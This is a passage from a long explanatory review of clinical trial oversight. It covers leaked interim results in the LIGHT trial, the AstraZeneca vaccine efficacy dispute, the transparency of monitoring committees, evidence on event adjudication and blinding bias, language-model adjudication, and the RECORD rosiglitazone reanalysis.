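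The next planned analysis, once half of the events had occurred, did not confirm the benefit. There had been 90 events on Contrave and 102 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.66 to 1.17). Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* (2015), which reproduces the press release from the Cleveland Clinic, the hospital that led the trial, reports that the second quarter of the events alone included 55 on Contrave and 43 on placebo. Adding deaths from other causes, 26 on the drug and 17 on placebo, brought the overall ratio to 0.95.

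Steven Nissen, who chaired the trial's executive committee, told NEJM's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015) that nobody could be sure why the trend had reversed. The early benefit may have been luck, or the drug may have become harmful with longer use. His committee had voted unanimously to end the trial and release the new figures, because patients were taking Contrave in the mistaken belief that it protected their hearts. After six weeks of negotiation, the companies announced on 12 May that the trial had ended but did not give the figures, which the Cleveland Clinic published minutes later.

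Orexigen argued in its defence that it had duties to other regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, and "fiduciary duties to shareholders". A company does owe its investors accurate information, but if that duty overrode a confidentiality agreement, any company with encouraging interim results could make the same argument. Orexigen also resisted publishing the 50% results, saying it did not have the full data. It had also lacked the full data in March, although it did state then that Contrave's effect on the heart was not established.

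People close to the trial disagree about when it became useless. The FDA thought that telling 100 people was enough to ruin it. Nissen thought the trial could have continued after that, but not after the securities filing. McGuire wasn't sure that even the filing had ruined it, because three months later the committee had seen no change in the drop-out rate. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports that Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA official, and Bruce Psaty also thought LIGHT could have continued if the investigators had published the 50% results to correct the first impression.

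The leak clearly destroyed confidence in the trial, but there is little evidence that it had yet biased the data. LIGHT stopped with 64% of its planned events, enough to rule out a doubling of risk but not a 40% increase. Patients therefore went on taking the drug without knowing whether it raised their risk by that much.

Sharfstein suggested that the investigators could send interim results to the FDA without going through the company. This seems a better remedy than stricter promises of confidentiality. Pfizer's chief executive did not have to choose between informing investors and protecting the trial, because he didn't know how torcetrapib was doing. Nissen thought the existing system had worked in every other trial of this kind, about a dozen in all, but some leaks may have gone undetected.

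### What trialists would share

Smaller disclosures than Orexigen's are harder to judge. A sponsor may want to know only the total number of events so far, or how likely the trial is to succeed. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research once asked for the conditional power of a warfarin trial it was funding (the chance of success given the results so far) to help decide whether to continue the funding. The monitoring committee refused. The trial's leaders then asked experienced trialists whether a committee should release such figures, and all of the more than two dozen who replied said it should not.

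A larger survey found much less agreement. Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and colleagues (2018), in *Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*, invited about 3,100 members of two professional societies to say what a committee should share with outsiders during a trial:

| Interim information | Would share it with someone outside the committee |
|---|---|
| Event rate in both groups combined | 64% |
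| Event rate in the control group | 37% |
| Conditional power, assuming the effect seen so far continues | 36% |
| Conditional power, assuming the effect the designers hoped for | 39% |

One reason respondents gave for sharing the combined rate was that most sponsors can calculate it anyway. The control group's rate is more revealing, because anyone who has both rates can work out the treatment group's rate. Borg Debono and colleagues illustrate the control group's rate with 15 deaths among 250 patients on placebo, and the combined rate with 80 deaths among 700 patients. If these figures came from the same trial, 65 of the 450 patients on the new treatment would have died, or 14% compared with 6% on placebo.

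Only 12% of those invited responded, and many of them skipped questions. Most of those who gave a profession were statisticians, who should understand this arithmetic better than most people. Even so, more than a third of those who answered would share a number that could reveal which treatment was ahead. Some had also worked under charters that allowed such sharing, 19 of 207 respondents for conditional power based on the effect so far and 16 for the control group's rate.

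The case for letting one monitoring committee see another's results is stronger. Chalmers, Altman and colleagues (2013), in *Data sharing among data monitoring committees and responsibilities to patients and science*, argue that a committee may need unpublished data from similar trials to protect its own patients. CARET's committee stopped its trial partly because of Finnish results, but those had already been published. If two trials of the same drug are running at once, each may have too few deaths to cause concern even when the combined number is enough. Sharing would let more people know the results, but all of them would have promised to keep the results secret.

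### AstraZeneca's vaccine: an objection in public

In the LIGHT trial, the company published information that the monitoring committee wanted to keep secret. In March 2021, a monitoring board objected to what another company had published, and the objection became public within hours.

On 22 March, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had an efficacy of 79% in a trial of about 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. This means the disease rate was 79% lower in vaccinated people than in people on placebo. The figure used data up to 17 February. The monitoring board, 11 experts appointed by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had already told the company that it considered this estimate unstable because many possible cases still needed adjudication. Data up to 16 March gave an efficacy of 75%, which the 33 unresolved cases could have lowered to 69%.

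Late on Monday, the board wrote to AstraZeneca and government officials that the company had chosen the most favourable figure instead of the most recent and complete one. The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data that overstated effectiveness* (2021), a reprint of a Washington Post article, quotes the letter, which somebody had leaked to the Post. The board did not go to the public itself, but the NIH announced early on Tuesday that the board had raised concerns.

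AstraZeneca replied that it had set the February cut-off in advance and that newer data were consistent with its announcement (Kahn, 2021, *AstraZeneca's U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap*). That Thursday it published an updated figure of 76% (Fortune, 2021).

Both sides were partly right. The true figure was closer to the company's than the board had feared, and nobody disputed that the vaccine worked. But while fixing a cut-off in advance stops a company from choosing the date after seeing the results, it doesn't justify announcing the older of two analyses when the newer one is less favourable. Adrian Hill, one of the vaccine's developers, thought the board's behaviour had damaged public confidence, but confidence might have suffered more if the board had said nothing and the lower figure had appeared weeks later.

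The outcome depended on who had appointed the board. A committee that answers only to a company would normally send such a letter only to that company. David DeMets, who had served on monitoring committees for nearly half a century, told the Post that committees very rarely challenge press releases. That may be because sponsors seldom misrepresent results, or because most committees stop work before the press release appears.

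### What published trials and registries reveal

Readers of a published trial often can't tell whether it had a monitoring committee. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* (Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues, 2008) examined 1,772 trials published in eight leading journals between 2000 and 2005. Only 470 of the articles, or 27%, mentioned a committee. Another 116 mentioned an interim analysis without stating that a committee had reviewed it.

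Registries, the public databases where researchers list their trials, give higher figures. *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Machado, Mainoli and colleagues, 2023) examined 13,928 trials in children. About 40% of the entries reported a committee, 49% reported none, and the question was blank in 11%. Blanks had become more common since 2018. Committees were less common in industry-funded trials (40%) than in NIH-funded ones (60%).

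Two earlier reviews of published trials in children found that only 17% and 18% of the articles gave any such information. The samples differ, but if the registry is roughly right, more than half of committees go unmentioned when the results are published. Even when an article mentions one, the reader may not recognise it. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* found 16 different names for these committees in 89 articles.

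Most published recommendations are those that ended a trial. In the review by Tharmanathan and colleagues, 586 trials had a committee or an interim analysis. Of these, 53 stopped early for benefit, 22 for harm, 28 for futility and 26 for other reasons. The rest ran to their planned end or beyond it. In 28 trials, with nearly 80,000 participants in total, someone had recommended a change, usually to the number of patients, that could have biased the result.

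One of these was CAPRICORN, a trial of the beta-blocker carvedilol after heart attacks. Its monitoring committee noticed that fewer patients than expected were dying in the trial as a whole. The steering committee then added a second main endpoint, death or hospital admission for heart disease, and gave it most of the permitted risk of a false positive. Deaths alone now needed a p-value below 0.005. The final p-values were 0.03 for deaths and 0.30 for the new endpoint, so the trial failed, although it would have succeeded under the original rules. Readers can judge the decision to change the endpoints because the investigators described it. The count would miss trials whose investigators were less open.

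Charters are harder to find than committees or recommendations. For *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (2025), Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues asked the researchers who had published 18 Covid-19 trials in three leading journals for their charters, and received four. They asked the investigators of nine more trials and received one. They found another five attached to published articles and three in lawsuit records. Only five of the 13 charters came from commercial trials.

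### Publishing charters and minutes after a trial

The 13 charters contained details that readers of the results would want to know. In a company's breast cancer trial, the committee could see only masked data, and the charter gave it no way to request unmasked data. Most experts on monitoring consider that unsafe. Only two charters, both for publicly funded trials, set out what would happen if the committee and the trial's leaders disagreed. One provided for an outside arbitrator. The other allowed the committee to disband but barred its members from announcing what they had recommended, even if they resigned over a misleading press release.

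ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, already accepts protocols and analysis plans. *Bringing data monitoring committee charters into the sunlight* (2023) recommends that it also accept committees' charters, and that researchers upload them voluntarily. *The Case for Access to Data Monitoring Committee Charters* (Zarin, Wittes and colleagues, 2024) proposes uploading them when the trial is complete. Investors can no longer gain from knowing the stopping rules by then, so the main reason for secrecy is gone.

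There seems to be no good argument against uploading charters. A sponsor could black out anything confidential, as AI developers do with parts of their risk reports, and there would usually be little to black out. The proposal's weakness is that uploading would be voluntary, and a company whose charter kept the committee from seeing the treatment codes would be the least likely to do it. Eckstein and colleagues suggest requiring publication or creating incentives for it, which a journal could do by refusing to print a trial's results without the charter.

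It is harder to decide whether to publish closed minutes. Only the minutes and tables can show whether a committee missed a warning or saw it and had a good reason to wait. For the rofecoxib trial APPROVe, they might show whether the committee could have acted years earlier.

But members who expect strangers to read their words may be more careful about what they say. A cardiologist might not mention a suspicion that a drug is dangerous if the evidence is too thin to defend in public, and the purpose of a closed session is to hear such suspicions early. Members must also consider lawsuits, since only one of the 13 charters expressly provided for the sponsor to indemnify them. *The Data Monitoring Committee* (2023), a commentary on how committees should work, argues that minutes should include the recommendation and, if necessary, the reasons for it, without attributing opinions to individuals.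 It also opposes recording the meetings.

Minutes that leave out disagreements among members would be safer to publish but less informative, because readers couldn't tell a three-to-two split from a unanimous decision. Members who expected publication might also cut the minutes to a single sentence. The tables of interim results are better suited to publication because they contain no opinions, the committee can't make them vaguer without hurting its own work, and an outside statistician could use them to check whether the results had crossed a stopping boundary. Once the trial ends, there is little reason to keep the tables secret if the sponsor removes details that could identify patients.

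Neither side has offered much evidence on how strongly publicity would inhibit discussion. A large public funder could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of its new committees that it will publish their minutes, then comparing how often members in each half ask for extra analyses or recommend a change to the trial.

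## Studies comparing adjudicated events with the events investigators reported

Both the confidential tables that monitoring committees read during a trial and the results published later depend on the count of events. Many trials keep the adjudication committee's verdicts and the hospital investigators' original diagnoses, so researchers can analyse the trial with each set and see whether the committee changed the result. In blinded trials it hardly ever does. The evidence from unblinded trials is harder to interpret, partly because the usual procedure can't detect one of the errors that matter most.

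### From a suspected stroke to a verdict

The POINT trial tested whether adding clopidogrel to aspirin prevents further strokes in people with a recent minor stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage that clears by itself). Farrant, Easton and colleagues (2019) describe how its adjudication committee worked in *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results*. A review began when an investigator reported a suspected stroke, heart attack or bleed. The hospital then uploaded a file containing the discharge summary, specialists' notes, brain scan reports, laboratory values and a short account of the event.

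Someone also has to remove the drug's name and any other clues to the treatment from such a file. For example, a note that the patient had started to bruise easily could suggest clopidogrel.

Software chose two reviewers at random from the relevant specialty, and each classified the event independently. If they disagreed, a third reviewer judged the case. If the third agreed with neither, the committee's chair decided.

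Reviewers apply written definitions. In ADVANCE, a large diabetes trial, an event normally had to meet two of three criteria to count as a heart attack: typical symptoms lasting at least 15 minutes, changes on the electrocardiogram, and raised blood markers of heart damage. Definitions are of little use if investigators' report forms don't match them. POINT's main endpoint included "ischaemic vascular death", but the form gave investigators no way to report one, and investigators and the committee agreed on only 58% of these deaths.

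The reviewers in both trials confirmed or rejected a diagnosis the investigator had already made, so their judgement was not fully independent. Committees also differ in which patients they consider. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, found that some review only the events hospitals report, some also review additional events, and some assess every patient. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, report little consensus on the best procedure.

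### Errors that a committee can and cannot correct

Suppose a trial has 5,000 patients in each group, and 500 in the control group and 400 in the drug group have a heart attack, so the true risk ratio is 0.80. Suppose also that a blinded committee reviews every event the hospitals report and judges each one correctly.

| What the hospitals do | Control events reported | Drug events reported | Risk ratio as reported | Risk ratio after review |
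|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every event correctly | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Add 100 false events to each group | 600 | 500 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Add 100 false events to the control group and 50 to the drug group | 600 | 450 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Fail to report 60 events in the drug group | 500 | 340 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

If careless diagnosis in a blinded trial adds 100 false heart attacks to each group, the drug looks less effective than it is, because it has no effect on the false ones. Unblinded investigators who believe in the drug may report more false heart attacks in the control group, which makes the drug look more effective than it is. The adjudication committee corrects both errors by removing the false events.

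Adjudication can't correct for events that investigators fail to report. If investigators dismiss 60 heart attacks in the drug group as indigestion and never report them, the committee receives no files on those patients. It confirms every event it reviews, and the ratio stays at 0.68.

The share of diagnoses that a committee confirms is therefore a poor measure of bias. In this example, the committee would confirm 82% when hospitals add 100 false events to each group, 86% when they add more to the control group, and 100% when they fail to report events, the case with the largest bias.

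Missed events distort the ratio only if hospitals miss a larger share in one group than in the other. If they missed 10% of the events in both groups, the counts would be 450 and 360, and the ratio would still be 0.80. But small imbalances matter in a large trial. If the drug did nothing and each group had 500 heart attacks, failing to report 60 of those in the drug group would produce a ratio of 0.88 and a z-score of about 2, enough for a useless drug to pass the usual test. Those 60 people are 0.6% of the trial's patients. In a trial a tenth of the size, hospitals would have to miss heart attacks in about 2% of patients to produce the same z-score, because a larger trial reduces the effect of chance but not of bias.

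The remedy for unreported events is to search for them. ADVANCE staff did this throughout the trial, checking all the information on serious events and follow-up visits, including laboratory results that might reveal kidney disease.

### Trials analysed twice

The largest collection of these comparisons is Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a 2016 review of 47 trials with 275,078 patients. For each trial, the reviewers calculated the treatment's odds ratio from the events the investigators reported and again from the committee's adjudicated events, then divided the first by the second. A result below 1 means the investigators' events made the treatment look better than the committee's did.

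The average ratio was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.04. In the invented trial, this method would give 0.93 if investigators added more false events to the control group, so the review is good evidence against an average bias of that size and kind. But the method would give exactly 1.00 if investigators failed to report 60 events and the committee reviewed only reported ones, because both odds ratios would be wrong by the same amount.

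ADVANCE is a more demanding test, because its committee looked for missing events and because the trial made one blinded and one unblinded comparison in the same 11,140 patients. The blinded comparison was between a blood pressure pill and placebo. The unblinded one, in which doctors and patients knew who was receiving which treatment, was between intensive and standard control of blood sugar. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) reports that investigators recorded main-endpoint events in 2,443 participants. The committee confirmed 2,077 of these and added 48.

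| Comparison in ADVANCE | Risk reduction, investigators' events (95% interval) | Risk reduction, committee's events (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure pill (blinded) | 8% (−1% to 15%) | 9% (0% to 17%) |
| Intensive blood sugar control (unblinded) | 8% (1% to 15%) | 10% (2% to 18%) |

The committee rejected 27% of the non-fatal strokes and 23% of the non-fatal heart attacks. It also reclassified 95 deaths as cardiovascular, out of a final total of 542. These changes hardly affected the comparisons between groups, as happens when errors fall about equally on both. The blood sugar result is more informative, because the investigators could have favoured intensive treatment and there is no sign that they did.

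POINT's results were even closer. Investigators counted 129 patients with a main-endpoint event on clopidogrel and 170 on placebo, while the committee counted 121 and 160. The hazard ratio was 0.76 by the investigators' count and 0.75 by the committee's. The two agreed less often on major bleeding, at 78%, but both found that clopidogrel more than doubled it. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* reported hazard ratios of 0.39 and 0.40 from the two assessments in a small blinded cancer trial.

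Some endpoints are harder to judge. In ENOS, a stroke trial, investigators and adjudicators agreed only 54% of the time on how likely the treatment was to have caused a serious adverse event. Hata and colleagues also mention PURSUIT, a trial in patients with acute coronary syndromes (sudden blockages of the heart's blood supply), where investigators' and adjudicators' diagnoses of heart attack gave importantly different estimates of the drug's effect. A new heart attack is hard to recognise in a patient who may already have been having one when admitted.

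In a recent European stroke trial, local and central assessors disagreed on 25.8% of patients' disability scores, according to *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*. All three treatments looked ineffective on both sets of scores, but the odds ratio for metoclopramide was 0.73 on the local scores, with a confidence interval just reaching 1.00, and 0.84 on the central ones. If the local result had been slightly stronger, the choice of assessor would have determined whether the trial reported an effect for metoclopramide.

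Godolphin and colleagues pooled 14 stroke trials and found an average ratio of 1.02, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.10. They concluded that adjudication had not changed the result of any stroke trial they examined. Another 74 trials might have qualified but did not provide enough data. If researchers are less willing to share data when the two counts disagree, the available trials will make adjudication look less useful than it is.

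### Does it matter whether investigators are blinded?

In 35 of the 47 trials in the Cochrane review, the investigators did not know which treatment each patient received, and the average ratio was 1.00. In another ten, the committee reviewed only events that unblinded investigators had reported, and the ratio was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27), so the investigators' own counts made the treatment look slightly worse. In the remaining two, the committee identified events independently of the unblinded investigators, and the ratio was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12).

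This is roughly the pattern to expect if unblinded investigators fail to report some events in treated patients, since only a committee that searches for events itself could find the unreported ones. But two trials are far too few to establish that this happens, and both intervals include 1.

The statistical evidence for any difference by blinding is also weak. Godolphin and colleagues quote a p-value of 0.07 from the Cochrane review. The review's abstract gives 0.03 for a comparison of the three groups, while a rough calculation from the published intervals gives about 0.16. The 15 stroke trials that Godolphin and colleagues studied, six of them with unblinded investigators, showed no link with blinding. An older analysis of ten cardiovascular trials, which Farrant and colleagues cite, also found no difference between blinded and unblinded trials.

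Studies that measure the effect of blinding directly have produced much larger estimates. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covered 21 trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor had judged the same outcome in nearly all the same patients. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times that of the blinded assessors (0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would typically find about 0.51.

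Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors recorded fewer treatment failures, such as unhealed wounds, than blinded assessors did, with 35% fewer among patients on the new treatment and 18% fewer among controls. They were mostly overlooking bad outcomes in treated patients, which a committee that reviewed only reported events would have missed.

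A companion study, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials* (2014), did the same for time-to-event outcomes. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports its estimate as a ratio of hazard ratios of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93), or a 27% exaggeration.

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found no such effect. Their study, MetaBLIND, compared blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment. Its analysis of assessor blinding covered 397 trials with subjective outcomes and gave an average ratio of 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). The bias also did not grow as outcomes became more subjective, although one would expect it to. The result surprised the researchers, who did not know whether blinding mattered less than people believed or their method was at fault. They advised trialists to keep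 blinding.

Cancer trials are a useful case because many are unblinded. Their main endpoint is often progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, which depends on how someone reads a scan. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared local investigators' assessments with those of central reviewers. For progression-free survival, the ratio of local to central hazard ratios was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) in 92 reports, so a hazard ratio of 0.70 from central reviewers would be about 0.67 from local investigators. The proportion of patients whose tumours shrank did not differ on average between the two.

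That is reassuring about the published trials, but only 62% of the reports that used both local doctors and central reviewers to assess progression gave both results. Companies funded 93% of the reports in the analysis, and a company with two sets of results has a reason to publish the more favorable one. Central reviewers also depend on local doctors for the scans. Once a doctor decides that the cancer has grown, the patient often changes treatment and the trial's scans may stop, so a reviewer who disagrees may never see when it grew.

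### Why the designs disagree

The Cochrane review measures how often committees change investigators' results, while Hróbjartsson and colleagues measure how much knowing the treatment changes an assessor's judgement. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which a blinded committee checked unblinded doctors' assessments, because such committees often know the doctor's verdict or see only the reported events. The Cochrane review consists of trials with committees, so when it finds that a committee made no difference, the reason may be that there was no bias or that the committee was unable to detect it.

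The outcomes differ too. Hróbjartsson's trials mostly tested surgery and other procedures, and their assessors judged outcomes such as wound healing and the severity of angina. The ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, although the difference could be due to chance. An assessor's hopes probably have less influence on the diagnosis of a stroke when a brain scan confirms it.

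MetaBLIND's weakness is that it compares blinded trials with different, unblinded ones. The unblinded trials may also enrol a wider range of patients and check less carefully that patients take their pills. Both differences would make the treatment look less effective, which could hide exaggeration by the assessors. MetaBLIND's interval is also wide enough to allow an average exaggeration of 14%.

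All these averages combine assessors who favour the new treatment with others who are neutral or biased against it. In one trial Hróbjartsson analysed, of a drug for an eye infection, unblinded assessors strongly favoured the established intravenous form over the new tablet. Individual trials can therefore be seriously biased even when the average bias is near zero.

For subjective outcomes, the comparisons within trials are the better evidence, because the blinded and unblinded assessors judged nearly all the same patients, so little besides blinding could explain the difference in their results. A later survey of this research, *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies*, also concluded that unblinded assessors substantially exaggerate effects on subjective outcomes. There is no comparable evidence of a large bias for heart attacks and strokes, and ADVANCE is some evidence against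 one.

The effect of blinding may be different for harms. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that odds ratios for harm were about a third lower in trials whose participants were not blinded. Like MetaBLIND, it compared different trials with each other, so it has the same weakness. But if the finding is right, unblinded trials make drugs look safer than they are, possibly because people who know a patient is taking a promising drug report fewer of its side effects.

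### Costly ceremony or insurance?

Hata and colleagues call appointing an adjudication committee a "knee jerk response" in the design of large trials. The committee in the ADVANCE trial probably cost more than a million dollars, mostly for collecting extra records, translating them, paying reviewers and running the system. Its main statistical effect was to widen the confidence intervals slightly, because it discarded more events than it added. Godolphin and colleagues estimated that adjudication in nine stroke trials cost between £2,700 and £136,000, or about £2,300 for each verdict the committee changed.

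Cheaper methods than adjudication can also produce reliable diagnoses. ADVANCE chose strong hospitals with senior doctors, and Hata and colleagues suspect that careful selection can provide much of the assurance that adjudication does. In the follow-up of a trial of steroids given before birth, *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data* found that questionnaires combined with administrative records gave similar results to expert adjudication.

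Defenders can reply that adjudication is worth having even if it rarely changes a result, because it protects against the occasional trial in which biased diagnoses would. When Godolphin and colleagues simulated biased investigators in five stroke trials, misclassifying about 2% to 6% of participants was enough to change the results. Sponsors can't be sure in advance that investigators will stay blinded. Investigators may also take more care if they know that someone will check their diagnoses. And the cost is small for a drug company. A million dollars is about 2% of what the sponsor had spent on the blood pressure trial CONVINCE before abandoning it.

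A committee also leaves a record of who decided what, and whether they knew which treatment the patient had received. The company behind the Anturane trial had no such record to show the FDA. Public confidence is a benefit even when adjudication doesn't change the hazard ratio, although adjudication also adds a step that people can distrust, as the disputes over PLATO and FOURIER show.

For blinded trials with clearly defined endpoints, the critics of adjudication have the stronger case. The argument for adjudication as insurance is strong for unblinded trials such as the rosiglitazone trial RECORD, but a committee that waits for hospitals to send it files can't protect a trial against the most worrying problem, which is events that hospitals never report. Sponsors of unblinded trials would do better to pay for a search of every patient's records and to hide the investigator's diagnosis from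 the reviewers.

In current practice, most of the adjudicated trials in the Cochrane review already had blinded investigators. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* found that open trials, in which investigators know which treatment each patient receives, infrequently used blinded assessment and reported it poorly.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against reviewing only a random sample of patients, although it would be cheaper. If 3% of patients were misclassified, which could be enough to distort a trial, a sample of 200 would include about six of them, too few to show whether the errors favoured one group.

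### Automated adjudication

Software could change the costs of adjudication. *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure* (Cunningham, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested a language-processing model on hospital admissions in INVESTED, a multicentre trial. The model agreed with the human committee on 87% of admissions. The American College of Cardiology's *AI and The Changing Landscape of Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the model later improved to match the consistency of human reviewers.

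Results for other events vary. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports only 68% accuracy in classifying cardiovascular deaths. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* describes a specialised model, Fu-LLM, that identified deaths, hospital admissions and medication use from 1,046 accounts of follow-up telephone calls in a Chinese heart trial. It reports that Fu-LLM did better than human adjudicators and several general-purpose models, including GPT-4o. Those general-purpose models are now far behind the best available, so these figures probably understate what current systems could do.

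High agreement with a committee, like a high confirmation rate, is not enough to show that a model would leave a trial's result unbiased. A model that agreed with the committee on 95% of cases could still bias the result if its errors fell mostly in one treatment group, for example because staff had failed to remove clues to the treatment from the records. Developers should report errors separately for each treatment group, along with the hazard ratio calculated from the model's classifications.

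A model may be more useful for finding events. Paying doctors to read the complete records of 10,000 patients is rarely practical, but a model could read them all and send possible events to a blinded committee, whether or not the hospital had reported them. Researchers could try this on the stored records of a finished unblinded trial. If the model found more unreported heart attacks among patients on the drug than among controls, it would have detected the error that ordinary adjudication misses.

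## The second adjudication of heart attacks, strokes and deaths in the RECORD trial of rosiglitazone

Researchers have already searched the stored records of one finished unblinded trial, RECORD, for missed events, mostly by hand. In that trial, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) tested whether its diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) was safe for the heart. After an FDA reviewer disputed the count of heart attacks, a team at Duke University searched the records again and judged every suspected heart attack, stroke and death afresh. The results hardly changed, but this is less conclusive than it seems.

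### Open treatment, blinded adjudicators

European regulators approved rosiglitazone in 2000 with little evidence about its long-term effects on the heart. They required the company to run a large trial once the drug was on sale, according to *Rosiglitazone*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ (Cohen, 2010). That trial, RECORD, followed 4,447 people with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar was too high on one of two standard drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. Of these, 2,220 added rosiglitazone to the drug they were already taking, and 2,227 took both standard drugs.

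The trial was open-label, so patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was receiving. Home, Pocock and colleagues (2007), in *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes*, explain that there were too many preparations and dosing schedules to disguise, and that the two groups would start insulin at different points. The adjudication committee of five cardiologists, a neurologist and a diabetologist did not know which treatment each patient was receiving, and neither did the contractor's staff who screened reports of serious illness for possible events.

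Blinding the adjudicators could not correct for events that the hospitals never reported. RECORD was especially exposed to this problem because it counted a heart attack only if it led to hospital admission or death. If a patient rang the clinic with chest pain, a doctor who trusted rosiglitazone might offer an appointment the following week, while one who distrusted it might send the patient to hospital at once. Staff visited the hospitals to look for missing events, but Home and colleagues conceded that this reduced the risk of biased reporting and did not remove it.

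RECORD's aim made the problem more serious, because GSK only had to show that rosiglitazone was not much worse than the standard drugs. The trial would succeed if the confidence interval for the main endpoint, cardiovascular death or hospitalisation, stayed below a hazard ratio of 1.20. As in the LIGHT trial, anything that made the groups' results look more alike would help the sponsor. Home and colleagues gave the example of hospital stays for heart valve disease, which neither treatment was likely to have caused but which counted towards the endpoint in both groups.

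### The 2007 alarm and the early release of results

In May 2007 Kathy Wolski and the cardiologist Steven Nissen, who later led the LIGHT trial, published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 42 trials of rosiglitazone. It estimated that the risk of a heart attack was 43% higher on the drug, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%. Many of the trials were small and short, were designed to study blood sugar control, and had no adjudication of events.

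About two weeks later, RECORD's steering committee published the trial's interim results, which it had not planned to do. Including events still awaiting adjudication, 267 patients on rosiglitazone and 243 in the control group had reached the main endpoint, for a hazard ratio of 1.11 (0.93 to 1.32). The ratio for heart attacks was 1.23 (0.81 to 1.86). Heart failure was clearly more common on rosiglitazone, with 47 cases against 22. Evidence was also accumulating more slowly than planned, because 3.1% of patients a year reached the endpoint instead of the expected 11%.

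The committee published because it thought the meta-analysis might otherwise lead patients to leave the trial and bias the reporting of events. That was a real danger, but publishing inconclusive results that leaned against the drug could have had the same effects. The monitoring board, which had met on 24 May, recommended continuing the trial.

*Setting the RECORD Straight* (Nissen, 2010) gives a less flattering account, based on company emails that a US Senate committee had released. A peer reviewer had leaked the meta-analysis to GSK before publication, and the company unblinded RECORD about two weeks before it asked the steering committee to agree. One email proposed telling the committee, if it objected, "that a decision has been made, live with it". GSK told the BMJ that it had acted urgently to learn more about the risk to patients. Nissen was a party to the dispute, but the emails,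 which are stronger evidence than his opinion of them, suggest that the decision to release the results was less independent than the published article implied.

When the trial finished at the end of 2008, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the control group had reached the main endpoint, and the hazard ratio was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). RECORD had met its target, and the EMA accepted the result.

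### Thomas Marciniak's review

The FDA had not seen RECORD's protocol before the trial began. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer, wrote that if it had, "we would have judged it to be unacceptable". In October 2009 the agency asked him to review the trial's cardiovascular events. GSK had to give the FDA the individual case files as well as its statistical summaries, and one patient's file was 1,438 pages long. Marciniak read 549 case files, 278 from the rosiglitazone group and 271 from the control group.

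He described 11 kinds of problem in his report and to the BMJ's reporter. In some files he found an endpoint that the trial had missed. In others, staff had collected too little information to tell what had happened, especially about patients who had stopped treatment or dropped out. His most striking examples were eight patients, all taking rosiglitazone, whose possible events nobody had referred to the adjudication committee. If such lapses were equally likely in both groups, the chance of all eight falling in the same group would be about 1 in 128. He counted 70 serious problems, and those that favoured rosiglitazone outnumbered the others by four to one.

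A few such errors could have changed the finding on heart attacks. RECORD's adjudicators had confirmed heart attacks in 64 patients on rosiglitazone and 56 in the control group. Marciniak calculated that heart attacks in about 15 more patients on rosiglitazone (0.7% of that group) would have made the increase statistically significant, at a relative risk of 1.4.

His calculations were much sounder than his method of selecting and judging cases. Only 100 of the 549 files were a random sample. The rest came from cases whose adjudication had already been disputed, so the 70 problems don't show how common errors were across the trial. He presented the review as blinded, but an FDA colleague later wrote that he seemed to have removed the treatment details himself before judging the cases. Robert Temple's audit of the Anturane deaths had a similar flaw. Both reviews gave good reason for further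 review, though their own recounts were unreliable.

GSK denied any wrongdoing and said that an FDA inspection had found nothing that would undermine the data's reliability. In July 2010 the agency asked 33 outside advisers whether to withdraw the drug. The Endocrine Society's *Joint Statement for Health Care Providers* (2010) reports that they voted 20 to 12 against withdrawal, with one abstention. According to BioCentury's *FDA's Avandia problem* (2010), ten of the 20 wanted new limits on the drug's use, and the other ten would have kept it on sale with its existing label or an updated one.

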